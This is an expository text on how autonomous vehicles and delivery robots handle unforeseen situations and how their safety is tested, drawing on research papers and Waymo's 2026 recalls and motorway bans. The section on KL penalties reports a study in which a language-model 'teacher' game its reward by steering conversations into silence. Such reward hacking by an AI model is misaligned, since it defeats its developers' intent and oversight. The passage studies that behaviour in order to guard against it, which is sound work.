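Some requirements are missing because people find them too obvious to mention. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, point out that regulators assume a trained pilot or driver will behave professionally, without spelling out what that involves. For example, no rule requires a pilot to check continuously that the aircraft has both wings, because any pilot would notice if one came off. But there isn't a sensor for every fault that a person would find obvious, so an automatic pilot might correct for the instability and still choose manoeuvres that work only with two wings.

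A human pilot faced a similar situation when an engine exploded and set off many alerts that seemed unrelated. The pilot worked out what had happened and landed safely.

Fisher and colleagues suggest that engineers start from the tests people must pass to get a licence, and then add what the examiners take for granted. For example, examiners don't test whether a pilot would recognise that a noise she has never heard before is a bad sign, or whether she wants to stay alive. Some tests would also need replacing, because a program could memorise the answers to a written exam without being able to apply them.

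This would produce a better specification, but it would still be incomplete because someone has to think of each item on the list. The missing wing is included only because someone thought of it. The employer who tried to specify a cleaner's job for a robot had the same difficulty.

Fisher and colleagues therefore divide an autonomous system into three layers, which roughly resemble Rasmussen's levels of skill, rules and knowledge. The lowest handles reactions, such as keeping an aircraft level. The middle one follows rules, such as the rules of the air. The top one applies general principles, which pilots call airmanship, when no rule fits or following the rule would do harm. For example, if a drone is going to crash, its operator should warn air traffic control and cross a forbidden boundary to come down on empty land, rather than obey the boundary and hit a town. Engineers still have to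 work out how a system would recognise such a situation, which is probably the hardest part.

### Why recordings of people help least here

A yard driver with ten years' experience may have dealt with a flood only once. Engineers who want to copy her judgement then have a single example, which is too few for the statistical methods that remove noise and bias. The example may also be a bad one, since people err far more when a task is unfamiliar. A copy trained on her other trips is least reliable in conditions that those trips didn't cover.

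People often manage quite well in situations they don't understand. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes meeting his first "traffic break" after moving to California. In a traffic break, a police car joins the motorway with its lights on and weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, usually so that someone can clear an accident or debris ahead. Hogan didn't know what was happening, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police car.

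One driver's memory doesn't show how often people respond well to the unexpected, and Marron and colleagues say only that people cope "sometimes successfully and sometimes less so". But Hogan's reaction suggests that engineers should study how people act when they are confused as well as when they know the answer.

### Rules for when nothing makes sense

Marron and colleagues propose giving machines abstract rules for reacting to unforeseen situations, such as "when sensing danger, get away" and "when you cannot understand what is happening, slow down". Engineers would separately define which sensor readings count as danger or confusion and how each machine should respond. A car on a motorway might reduce its speed, while a delivery vehicle in a yard could stop at once. When a tsunami reached a road in Japan in 2011, drivers turned round and fled. A vehicle with a general rule about danger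 could do the same, even if its designers had never considered tsunamis.

The rule about slowing down works only if the software can detect that it has failed to recognise something. Marron and colleagues call an object unexpected if the system has no category for it, or has one but can't match the object to it. In both cases, the failed match could trigger the rule. But if a vehicle classifies deep water as wet tarmac with high confidence, the rule isn't triggered and the vehicle drives on at full speed.

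Describing objects by their properties would help when they match no known class. A program that must put everything it detects into a known class may mislabel a balloon or discard it. Recording the balloon as "large, soft, moving, blocking the way" would give the program enough information to stop, even without a name for it.

Even when the rule is triggered, the response may be wrong. In May 2026, Waymo recalled its robotaxis because of how they behaved on flooded roads. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, a car on a faster road that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane "may slow but not stop". Slowing is a sensible response to doubt, but it isn't enough if the water is deep enough to make the car lose control. Slowing can also be dangerous. A vehicle whose software can't interpret a flashing light should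 not brake halfway over a level crossing.

### Probing and looking ahead

A vehicle could also try to find out what it is dealing with. In an example from Marron and colleagues, a large unknown object blocks a delivery vehicle's narrow route through a plant. The vehicle photographs the object, searches the internet for similar images and gives it a slight push. If the object turns out to be an empty cardboard box, the vehicle can push it aside. Otherwise it can go round or call for help.

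To test a guess about an unfamiliar heap, a vehicle may need equipment that its normal work doesn't require, such as a robotic arm, or access to other machines' cameras. It also needs time and a safe way to run the test, so probing suits a yard much better than a motorway. Even in a yard, the heap might be a person asleep under a tarpaulin, and then a slight push would be a mistake. Engineers therefore have to rank the possible tests by the harm they could do, and the vehicle should look before it pushes.

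The vehicle should also monitor the results of its own actions. At a robotics competition in 2015, a robot from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology seems to have tried to step out of a car that was still moving. It began to shake and fell over. Marron and colleagues suggest that software that detected the movement or shaking might have prevented the fall.

If an automated vehicle can look further ahead, some surprises become ordinary obstacles. A factory's security cameras could show it what is round the corner. A weather forecast might show that snow will block the route, and an onboard simulation could predict whether a parked car that has just switched on its lights is about to pull out.

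A simulator used to plan routes depends on general knowledge, such as that boxes stay where they are while people move about. It can't predict the behaviour of something it doesn't contain. If it isn't programmed with the fact that balloons can drag along the ground in the wind, it may treat a balloon as a large box and plan a route close beside it. Cameras and forecasts help in more situations, because they can show that a road is blocked without the software needing to identify the cause.

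### Copying others nearby

Some of the drivers who fled from the tsunami had probably not seen the wave and turned round only because others did. Marron and colleagues propose that machines also take cues from what others do. For example, if a car's lane is empty but there is a long queue in the next one, the empty lane is probably closed further on, and the car should join the queue.

Copying the people nearby lets a machine use what they know without understanding it. This fails if nobody is nearby or if the others have a different reason for what they are doing. A queue may be waiting for an exit that the car doesn't need, and everyone in a yard may roll through the stop line out of habit. Copying can also fail if the other vehicles run the same software. If several human drivers avoid a lane, that is fairly good evidence that something is wrong with it. But when ten identical robotaxis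 enter a lane, their agreement adds little to the evidence from one, because they would all make the same mistake. A machine that copies its neighbours should therefore give less weight to vehicles that run its own software.

### Asking for help

As a last resort, the vehicle can ask a person for help. Marron and colleagues say its designers would first have to decide whether it should contact a person or another machine, whether the helper should be nearby or in a control room, what skills the helper needs, and what information the vehicle should send. They also recommend letting people help without being asked, since a vehicle may not detect that it is in trouble. A passer-by should be able to warn it of danger ahead, and a control room should be able to stop it.

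*Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated delivery robot that learns when it needs a person. For each action, it can leave the job to a person, ask for approval, act under supervision, or act alone. It learns from people's responses which of these works best in each situation.

If a supervisor's responses seem random, the robot looks for a relevant feature missing from its description of the situation. Suppose it treats all closed doors alike, and the supervisor approves only half of its attempts to open one. Once it distinguishes light doors from heavy ones, it may find that she always lets it open the light ones and never the heavy ones. The method assumes that she is consistent and that the robot's sensors can detect whatever she bases her decisions on, including sounds.

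A helper can do less when the vehicle is moving fast. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 280 metres while someone in a control room spends ten seconds looking at the picture. The yard vehicle can stop and wait for help. A single cause, such as a power cut that turns off every traffic light in a city, could also leave a whole fleet needing help at the same moment.

### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

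An automated system defers when it hands a decision to a person instead of acting on it. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) presents an imitator that defers when its models of the person make different predictions, and proves limits on how often it defers.

The imitator starts with a list of candidate policies, any of which could be the driver's, and gives each a weight that reflects how plausible it is. Whenever the driver makes a decision, the imitator raises the weights of the candidates that predicted it well and lowers the others. Before acting, the imitator selects each candidate whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that candidate and all the more plausible ones, where α is a small number that the engineers choose.

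The imitator then takes each possible action with the lowest probability that any serious candidate gives that action. If these probabilities add up to less than one, the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks instead of acting.

Suppose two candidates remain for the driver who slows at the empty crossing, because the recordings do not show why she slows. One slows for the painted stripes and the other slows at that particular place. At the old crossing, both give a 95% chance of slowing and a 5% chance of driving on. The lowest figures for the two actions add up to 100%, so the imitator never asks her there. When a contractor paints a temporary crossing further on, her reason for slowing begins to matter. The first candidate gives a 95% chance of slowing there and the second gives 5%. The lowest figure is now 5% for each action, so the imitator asks her with a probability of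 90%.

As long as the driver's true policy is among the serious candidates, the imitator is never more likely than she is to choose any particular action by itself. If she would never do something, neither will the imitator. The chance that her policy ever drops out of the serious candidates is at most α / w, where w is the weight it had at the start. The limit on asking is

expected sum, over all steps, of (probability of asking)³ ≤ A × (24 / w + 12) / α³

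Here A is the number of possible actions. The sum can stay finite only if the probability of asking shrinks towards zero, though the imitator may never stop asking completely. For example, an imitator that asked with probability 1/√t at step t would satisfy this kind of limit and ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps.

Earlier theory, including the bounds on copying errors by Ross and colleagues, assumed that the learner can start over repeatedly. This result also covers a vehicle that can't be replaced each time it crashes.

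Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on an invented travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, each of whom leaves if the choices clearly don't fit their tastes. The imitator had about 531,000 candidate policies. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it queried the agent about 487 times per run on average, and no client left. Clients wanted a restaurant in roughly three out of eight steps, so the imitator queried the agent on about 4% of restaurant choices.

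The proven limit is far less encouraging than this result. With α set to 10⁻¹⁴, as in the experiment, and equal starting weights, the chance of losing the agent's true policy is at most about five in a billion, but the right-hand side of the formula is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The proof therefore shows that the questions eventually become rare, but it gives no useful estimate of when. Reducing α tenfold for more safety raises the limit a thousandfold.

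The proof also assumes that the person's true policy is on the list, which Cohen and colleagues admit is often unrealistic. The engineers have to choose α without knowing w, and someone has to be available to decide whenever the imitator defers. The guarantee is only that the imitator will act much as the driver would, so it is of little use in a situation as new to her as to the machine.

### Why staying close to a copy can fail

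Engineers often want a system to do better than a copy of a person's judgement. They can train the copy further to earn a reward, such as points for fast deliveries, while penalising it for departing from what the original copy would do. Developers of language models have used this method widely. The penalty is meant to stop the system from doing anything the person wouldn't do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) showed that this can fail in new situations, because the penalty measures how far the system departs from the copy, not from the person.

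The usual penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If the trained system always takes the same action at a given step, the penalty for that step is again the logarithmic loss, calculated from the probability that the copy assigns to that action. The penalty is 6.9 if that probability is one in a thousand. It is infinite if the probability is zero, so the system can never take that action.

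Suppose a contractor hangs tape across the short road. The driver would never drive through it, so a penalty based on her own policy would rule that out completely. But the recordings never show her encountering tape, so a copy that makes calibrated predictions can't be certain what she would do, and may give driving through it a probability of one in a thousand. The penalty based on the copy is then only 6.9, and a strong enough incentive to save time can outweigh it and lead the vehicle to break the tape.

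Cohen and colleagues proved a general version of this result for an ideal copy, which considers every policy a computer could run and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For any event that has never happened, each candidate policy that acts like the driver has a counterpart that acts like her until the event and then pursues the reward by any means. Both fit the recordings equally well, so no amount of recording can provide evidence for one over the other.

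The second candidate needs only a slightly longer program. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the second candidate keeps at least 1/2²⁰, or about one millionth, of the first candidate's weight. The penalty for switching to its behaviour is then at most about 14, however long the vehicle continues that way. In the theorem, the limit on the penalty depends on the length of the shortest program that can describe the event and the reward, plus a number related to the copy's own predictions.

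More recordings help, but extremely slowly. As they accumulate, the simplest event that has never happened becomes more complex, but its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. Cohen and colleagues remark that developers of driverless cars know this problem from practice, since they keep encountering new road conditions even with enormous collections of data.

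The researchers also tested the idea on a language model called Mixtral. They trained it to play a teacher and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. An unmodified Mixtral played the student and was also the copy that the teacher had to stay close to. The teacher had a total penalty budget of 10 or 20 per conversation.

With a budget of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half marks, so mutual silence brought a steady reward. The first silences used much of the budget, but after that the copy predicted more silence, so staying silent used almost none of it. With a budget of 10, the teacher used nearly all of it moving towards silence and partly succeeded. Another language model rated the unmodified teacher better than the budget-20 version about 89% of the time, and better than the budget-10 version about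 85% of the time.

A budget of 10 corresponds to behaviour with a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering a student with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the system's behaviour stayed close to the copy's but moved far from that of the people the copy had learned from.

The theorem concerns an ideal predictor that nobody can build. The experiment supports the argument's claim that a copy may leave the penalty for simple, unhuman behaviour low enough for further training to exploit. It does not test the argument's other claim that the behaviour which earns the most reward is usually simple. The danger grows as the training improves, because a weakly trained delivery vehicle might never discover that it can drive through tape.

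The proposed repair measures the penalty from the lowest probabilities used by the imitator that asks for help. As long as the driver's true policy is a serious candidate, these probabilities are never higher than the driver's own, so an action she would never take has an infinite penalty again. The principle becomes "don't do anything I mightn't do". The vehicle would have to stop and ask whenever no action qualified. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a realistic task. Training several models and comparing their answers is a rough substitute, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend it where a mistake could be catastrophic, because the models might all fail to account for the same possibility.

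### Waymo's closed lanes and police signals

Several of the practical remedies were in use on American motorways in 2026. On 11 and 19 April, six Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned roadworks, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had improved how the cars recognised closures. On 18 May, seven of its cars near San Francisco drove between cones marking a closed lane and into lanes with active roadworks.

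According to the filing, the software in the May events may have failed to recognise the roadworks, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the road, or both. Better recognition would not fix the second problem, because a car that had identified the cones correctly could still have driven between them to avoid something its software ranked as worse.

Waymo restricted motorway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. The remedy combined three of the ideas that Marron and colleagues had proposed. The new software slows the car when it detects that the car may be in roadworks, which applies an abstract rule to one kind of place. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned closures and made it easier for staff to assist a car remotely. It also corrected the priorities and improved the response to emergency vehicles in roadworks. The cars began returning to motorways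 on 25 June, and by 29 June every car that could drive without a person had the new software.

In November, three Waymo cars entered active roadworks on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The same week, another appeared to try to get past police during a traffic break, as KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reported. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's motorways from 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The ban is to last until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. It was the second halt to the company's motorway rides in California that year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

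Waymo replied that the Route 101 incidents had involved no injuries or collisions, and that it was working with the DMV and other officials to resume service (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It also paused motorway driving in its other markets to "evaluate our performance". *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reported that the pause affected Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well as the two Californian areas. On 20 November Waymo issued a further recall, which according to Hogan covers closed motorway lanes and junctions where a police officer or city worker directs traffic by hand.

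People had already imagined situations like these. Harel and colleagues listed police signals and badly marked diversions as hard cases in 2019, and Waymo had recalled its cars over roadworks five months before the ban. Listing hard cases helps developers decide what to test, but they can know about a kind of event for years and still meet versions of it that their software handles badly, because cones, signs and gestures come in so many arrangements.

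The November incidents also show that the June remedy was not enough, though they don't show which part failed. If the software never registered possible roadworks, the car would not have slowed down for them or had a reason to ask for help. Any rule for handling confusion has this weakness, because the software must first detect the confusion. Fewer cars were involved, three against seven, but judging whether the remedy reduced the risk would also require knowing how many closures the fleet had passed correctly.

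The simple remedies would more clearly have worked in the traffic break. The police car had its lights on and was plainly behaving oddly, so a car that slowed down when it met something strange, or copied the human drivers around it, would have stayed behind. A general rule for traffic directed by hand is harder to write. As Hogan points out, the car may lose sight of the officer, or the person waving it through a red light may not be an officer. If the car obeyed anyone who waved, a prankster could control it, but ignoring everyone who waved would mean ignoring real officers too, which was the original fault.

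Waymo's point that nobody was hurt is fair, and its cars crash less often than human drivers overall. But the DMV was worried about workers who stand in a closed lane because they believe no traffic can enter it, and even one car that gets through without hitting anyone makes it less safe for them to rely on that belief.

Emergency services in California can also intervene without waiting for a car to detect a problem. Under rules adopted in 2026, they can send a company an electronic order to direct its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. This should work well for a fire or a planned closure, but less well for a traffic break that police start at short notice, because a car at 60 miles an hour covers two miles in two minutes.

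## Checking that the system decides as intended

In June 2026 Waymo gave its cars new software to keep them out of closed motorway lanes, but in November some of them still drove into roadworks. Developers test their systems to find such faults before the public does, and they need to know the right answer to judge the results. They know a car should stay out of a closed lane, but nobody has ever said what the right answer is for many of the yard driver's decisions.

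As with the worn grass, people often notice a need only when they see a product that doesn't meet it. Harel and colleagues think this is partly why many programmers now show users an early version and then revise it. Testers of a yard vehicle should therefore also look for problems that no written requirement rules out. It might splash people while crossing a puddle, startle them by appearing silently beside them, or get tangled in loose rope.

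A person watching the vehicle would notice these things, but engineers run far more simulated trips than people can watch. A program that checks the trips can flag only what someone has specified. Harel and colleagues thought it would be nearly impossible to automate the search for unexpected behaviour without first defining what "unexpected" means.

### The replacement test

Sifakis (2023), in *Testing System Intelligence*, proposed a formal way to check whether a machine can take over a person's job. He based it on the Turing test, in which an examiner exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. His replacement test covers any task, including physical ones. Engineers choose a success criterion P, which is either true or false of each result. The vehicle can replace the driver if

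for every test case t: whenever the driver's result satisfies P, the vehicle's result also satisfies P

Suppose the driver handles 950 of 1,000 test cases successfully and the vehicle handles 990. Despite its better total, the vehicle can replace her in Sifakis's sense only if she also failed all ten of the cases it failed. The vehicle may succeed in cases where she fails, so the test allows it to correct her errors.

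For the test, engineers must define the context, such as road types, speeds and weather. They also need a method for choosing test cases and an oracle, a program or person that decides whether each result satisfies P. Most importantly, they need P itself. If P is "no collision, and delivery within ten minutes", a vehicle that drives over the empty crossing without slowing passes. If P also requires slowing there, someone has already decided that the driver's slowing was not a mistake.

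The yard driver could serve as the oracle. Engineers would show her replays of the vehicle's trips and ask whether each decision was acceptable, so she would not have to write down her standards in advance. Sifakis accepts human oracles if their criteria are unambiguous and they can justify their verdicts. The driver could judge perhaps a few hundred replays, and she might judge the same one differently on another day. Her driving also varies, so a given case does not always have the single "driver's result" that the formula assumes.

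Vehicles that each pass the test alone may still cause problems as a group. For example, thirty vehicles could block the yard if each waits for the others. Sifakis therefore extends the test to groups. A fleet of vehicles replaces a group of drivers, and the criterion can include the absence of congestion.

No one can run every test case for a self-driving car, because the positions and speeds of vehicles vary continuously. Sifakis compared the problem with a vaccine trial. Researchers have no detailed model of how each person's body will respond, but they know how to choose a sample that represents the population. For driving, engineers can write many traffic rules formally and check them automatically, but Sifakis found no comparable method for choosing scenarios that represent real roads. For chatbots, he thought it was impossible even to define a criterion for judging the results, because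 nobody can state precisely which answers are right.

### How many miles prove that a vehicle is safe

The simplest test is to let the vehicle drive and count its failures. Suppose that its chance of a fatal crash is λ per mile, and that this chance is the same on every mile. The chance that it drives n miles without a fatal crash is

(1 − λ)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−λ × n) when λ is small

To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, engineers need a distance that a vehicle with rate λ would have at most a 5% chance of completing without a fatal crash. Setting e^(−λ × n) equal to 0.05 gives λ × n = ln 20, which is about 3. The distance is therefore

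n ≈ 3 / λ

To show that its death rate is no higher than one per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for American drivers, a self-driving vehicle would have to drive 300 million miles without a death. If one death occurred along the way, it would need about 470 million miles in total.

*Driving to Safety*, by Kalra and Paddock, uses the slightly higher American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and calculates that showing a death rate below that limit would take 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, instead of only showing that it is below a limit, would require data on about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, which the same fleet would need about 400 years to drive. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't establish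 a vehicle's safety before release by test driving alone.

Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so the formula gives only about 4 million miles. But all these distances apply only if the vehicle stays the same. If engineers change the software halfway through, the earlier miles are evidence about the old version, and the engineers have to argue that the new version is no worse.

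Testing would also be slow at a single yard. To show that the vehicle hits someone on fewer than one trip in 100,000, the plant's owner would need it to complete 300,000 trips without hitting anyone. At 50 trips a day, this would take more than 16 years.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. The cars were carrying passengers during this time, so most of the evidence came after the decision to release them. The table compares Waymo's crashes on city streets with the number expected if average human drivers had covered the same distance in the same places.

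| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury where vehicles collided at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury where one vehicle ran into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Waymo's researchers calculated the figures for human drivers from police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties. They left out motorways and gave more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, because crash rates vary widely within a city. They raised the human figure for injuries of any severity to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported, but made no such adjustment to the figure for serious injuries and deaths. They counted Waymo's crashes regardless of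 who was at fault.

Chance can't explain a difference this large. Even if Waymo had three serious crashes only through luck and should have expected nine, the reduction would still be about 84%. But the comparison is only with the average driver, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and paying attention. Waymo also does not yet report deaths separately, because it has not driven far enough in its areas for a reliable comparison.

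*Rise of the machines*, an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers, using about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. Researchers read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample there was small. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower overall, very close to Waymo's own figure.

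For San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. This figure and the institute's 35% can both be right, because the institute includes crashes without injuries and Waymo adjusts for its cars being concentrated in the busier parts of the city. A result can depend heavily on what researchers count and whom they compare the cars with.

A good average can hide complete failure in a rare situation. Suppose, with invented figures, that one kind of lane closure occurs once in 20 million miles, that the cars mishandle it every time, and that one mishandling in ten seriously injures someone. In 271 million miles, the cars would meet the closure about 14 times and seriously injure someone once or twice. Even with these crashes added to Waymo's three, the reduction would still be more than 90%.

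To prove by ordinary driving that they mishandle fewer than 5% of these closures, the cars would have to handle about 3 / 0.05 = 60 closures without a mistake, which would take 1.2 billion miles. Waymo's comparison also leaves out motorways, where the November incidents happened, and counts only crashes, so it excludes cases where a car drives past workers in a closed lane without touching anyone.

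### Tests built around difficult situations

Engineers can get more information per mile if they create the rare situations themselves, usually in simulation. They typically start from a description such as "one car overtakes another" and turn it into many specific tests. Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues automated this step in *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC* (2026). In one of their descriptions, a car starts 10 to 20 metres behind another in the same lane, pulls out to the left, and ends up 5 to 10 metres ahead in the original lane. Their program finds manoeuvres that fit the description, works out paths that real cars could follow, and checks that each finished simulation still matches the description.

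Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* and found that many published tests of this kind are badly designed. Some fail a vehicle for crashes it could not have avoided. One method produced 1,109 accidents, all caused by the simulated traffic around the vehicle. Another method produced 52 accidents, but they came from only four different situations, repeated with irrelevant changes.

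Other tests are too easy. Suppose two cars approach a merge at the same constant speed and collide only if their distances from it differ by 10 metres or less. If testers choose each distance at random between 0 and 100 metres, a car that ignores other traffic will pass 81% of the tests. Li and colleagues therefore count a pass only if the vehicle would have failed without changing its speed.

They designed their own tests around a single decision, whether to go or wait. The vehicle wants to cross or join a road where another car has priority, and there may be a stationary vehicle further along its route. It can safely go first if

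time it needs to reach the junction ≤ distance of the approaching car / speed limit

and it can then stop before the vehicle ahead. If the delivery vehicle needs 4 seconds to reach the junction and the limit is 10 metres per second, the approaching car must be at least 40 metres away. The hardest case that the vehicle can still manage is therefore a car at exactly 40 metres. By testing around that point, engineers can avoid both impossible and trivial cases.

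Li and colleagues ran these tests on eight openly available autopilots, four built from separate modules and four that were neural networks trained end to end. The tests covered merging, changing lanes, and crossing junctions with yield signs or traffic lights.

| What went wrong | How often | Autopilots affected |
|---|---|---|
| Went ahead when it should have waited | 0.8 to 71.5% of tests, depending on the autopilot and situation | All eight |
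| Passed a harder test but failed an easier one dangerously | 1.7 to 7.3% of tests | Five, including all four trained end to end |
| Waited when it could easily have gone | 12.7% of merging tests | One |
| Failed from a given starting position wherever the other vehicles were | Some or all of the starting positions tested | Six |

The researchers chose cases near the limit of what the vehicles could do, so the percentages are not crash rates. Open research systems are also probably weaker than Waymo's. The second row matters most for testing. Engineers usually assume that a system that passes a hard test will also pass easier versions of it, which Li and colleagues call rationality. If the vehicle merges safely in front of a car 40 metres away but hits one that started 60 metres away, engineers can infer little from the hard case and have to test the easier ones too.

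Engineers also rely on a property that the paper calls determinacy. If a vehicle brakes from 10 metres per second and stops correctly, a second test that starts from the point where it had slowed to 6 metres per second, at that speed, should end in the same stop. If the vehicle brakes differently depending on where the test begins, the first test doesn't show that it would stop correctly in the second. Most of the eight autopilots lacked these properties. Li and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently give strong enough guarantees for such systems, and recommended that developers design them to be rational and determinate from the start.

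A human driver would also fail some of these consistency tests. The yard driver takes a gap on Monday and refuses a similar one on Thursday. People accept this partly because her lapses affect only her own driving, whereas a software fault is present in every vehicle that runs the software. It is therefore reasonable to require the vehicle to be consistent, but this is a separate requirement from deciding as she does.

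### When the simulator and the road disagree

Some companies cite billions of simulated miles as evidence of safety. Sifakis objects that simulated miles prove nothing about the real vehicle unless someone shows how they relate to real miles, including how often each kind of road, traffic and weather occurs. The simulated vehicle must also behave as the real one would.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the difference between simulation and reality. A simulator that makes driving easier than it really is creates false confidence. For example, if its wet tarmac has too much grip, the delivery vehicle stops in time in the simulation but slides into the loading bay in the real yard. A simulator can also raise false alarms, so engineers spend time fixing faults that the real vehicle doesn't have. Results for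 the same driving system sometimes differ between simulators, and even between runs of the same simulator.

About three-quarters of the studies tried to narrow the gap, mostly by making the scenes, the other road users or the sensor data more realistic. It is harder to tell whether this makes the tests more trustworthy. A more lifelike picture of a trailer may not change the vehicle's decision, while a small error in the brakes could turn a pass into a fail. Only 61 of the 235 studies measured more than one kind of outcome, such as what the sensors detected and how the vehicle behaved, and even these measurements don't show which differences change a test's result.

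Engineers could check the simulator's accuracy by repeating a sample of the simulated tests with the real vehicle and counting how often the results agree. A factory yard is a good place for this because it is small and private, and they can move a dummy out from behind a real trailer. The comparison would be evidence of the simulator's accuracy only for the kinds of test they repeated. If they never ran the dummy test in heavy rain, they would still be relying on the simulator for those conditions.

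### Letting one checked case vouch for others

Harel and colleagues suggested that engineers check one scenario thoroughly and then use it to quickly gain assurance about many others that differ only by small physical changes. Software testers call this metamorphic testing. Its main advantage is that engineers don't need to know the right behaviour as often. They may not know how far the vehicle should slow for a half-hidden crossing, but they know that it should do the same if someone repaints the trailer beside the crossing from blue to green. If it behaves differently, they have probably found a fault, even if they can't say which behaviour was right.

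Li and colleagues found an example in LMDrive, an end-to-end autopilot. It merged successfully ahead of a car that was 35 metres from the merge point. When they added a second car behind the first, 45 metres from the merge point, LMDrive stopped and waited for both. They reasoned that the second car should have made no difference, because LMDrive would have merged ahead of the first one anyway. A nervous driver might also have waited, since the first car would have less freedom to brake with another close behind it. Testers can therefore disagree about which changes are irrelevant. Rotating the whole scene on the map is more clearly irrelevant, yet in earlier tests this alone could make an autopilot fail where it had passed.

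Engineers can use the mileage formula to decide how many variations to try. If they choose 300 at random from the range they care about and the vehicle handles all of them, they can be 95% confident that it fails in less than about 1% of that range. This is much easier than driving 300 million miles, but the conclusion applies only to the variations they thought to include.

Testers can't safely assume that a result for one case holds for similar cases if tiny changes in the input can change the system's decision. Neural networks sometimes classify two images differently even though a person can't tell them apart. Sifakis points out that this violates a basic requirement of testing, that equally good sets of tests should give similar results. He suggests that engineers might still cope if they could use statistics to find out what causes such errors and how common they are.

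Comparing related cases also can't reveal a mistake that the system makes consistently. A vehicle that copied the yard driver's habit of allowing too little room for a full load will stop equally late beside a blue trailer and a green one. The method detects noise well but mostly misses bias, unless engineers know how the decision should change. For example, they could add 500 kilograms to the load and check that the vehicle starts braking earlier.

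### Checking what the vehicle perceived

Even in a carefully checked scenario, a correct action can mislead testers, because the system may have misread the scene. Suppose the delivery vehicle is 1.5 metres wide and drives between two posts 1.6 metres apart. It may have measured the gap, or it may have mistaken one of the posts for a shadow. If someone then moves the posts to 1.4 metres apart, the vehicle will go round them in the first case and hit the misread post in the second.

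Harel and colleagues therefore want test equipment to record what is actually in the yard, what the vehicle has perceived and what state its own components are in. A test of the posts would count as a pass only if the vehicle also reported two posts with a gap of about 1.6 metres. They consider the usual measures of thorough testing inadequate, including the share of the program's code that the tests have run and the miles driven. At a minimum, they want a measure of how many different states of the vehicle and its surroundings the tests have covered, though that alone would not be enough either.

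Sifakis later seemed to reject part of this idea. In his 2023 paper he criticised researchers who want to show that a machine acts for the right reasons, because testers can check only what they can observe. The two positions are compatible if engineers build the vehicle to report what it perceives. Testers can then observe the reported width of a gap and check it with a tape measure, though they still cannot check whether the vehicle "wanted" to avoid the post.

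A network trained end to end turns camera images directly into steering, so it may not produce a list of objects. Engineers can have it output one as well, but they would need evidence that the list reflects what determined the steering. Without that evidence, they can move the posts closer together in small steps and check that the vehicle stops driving between them once the gap is too narrow. This tests perception indirectly and takes many more trials than reading a list would.

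### Safety cases and monitoring

Since each method leaves gaps, regulators have begun to ask manufacturers to combine them in a written argument called a safety case. UN Regulation 185, which requires a system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful driver, relies heavily on the safety case. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes the same approach in the draft of a sister regulation for other countries. It explains that a safety case is a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence meant to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The authorities judge whether the tests and simulations were suitable, and can demand demonstrations, audits or more testing.

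For the yard, one claim might be that the vehicle won't hit a person who steps out from behind a trailer. Engineers would divide this into smaller claims, such as that the vehicle slows near parked trailers, detects a person within a certain time, and can stop from its reduced speed on wet ground. The evidence could include simulated scenarios, trials with a dummy and measurements of the brakes. In the argument, the engineers have to explain why this evidence supports the claim, for instance why the simulated trailers are similar enough to the real ones.

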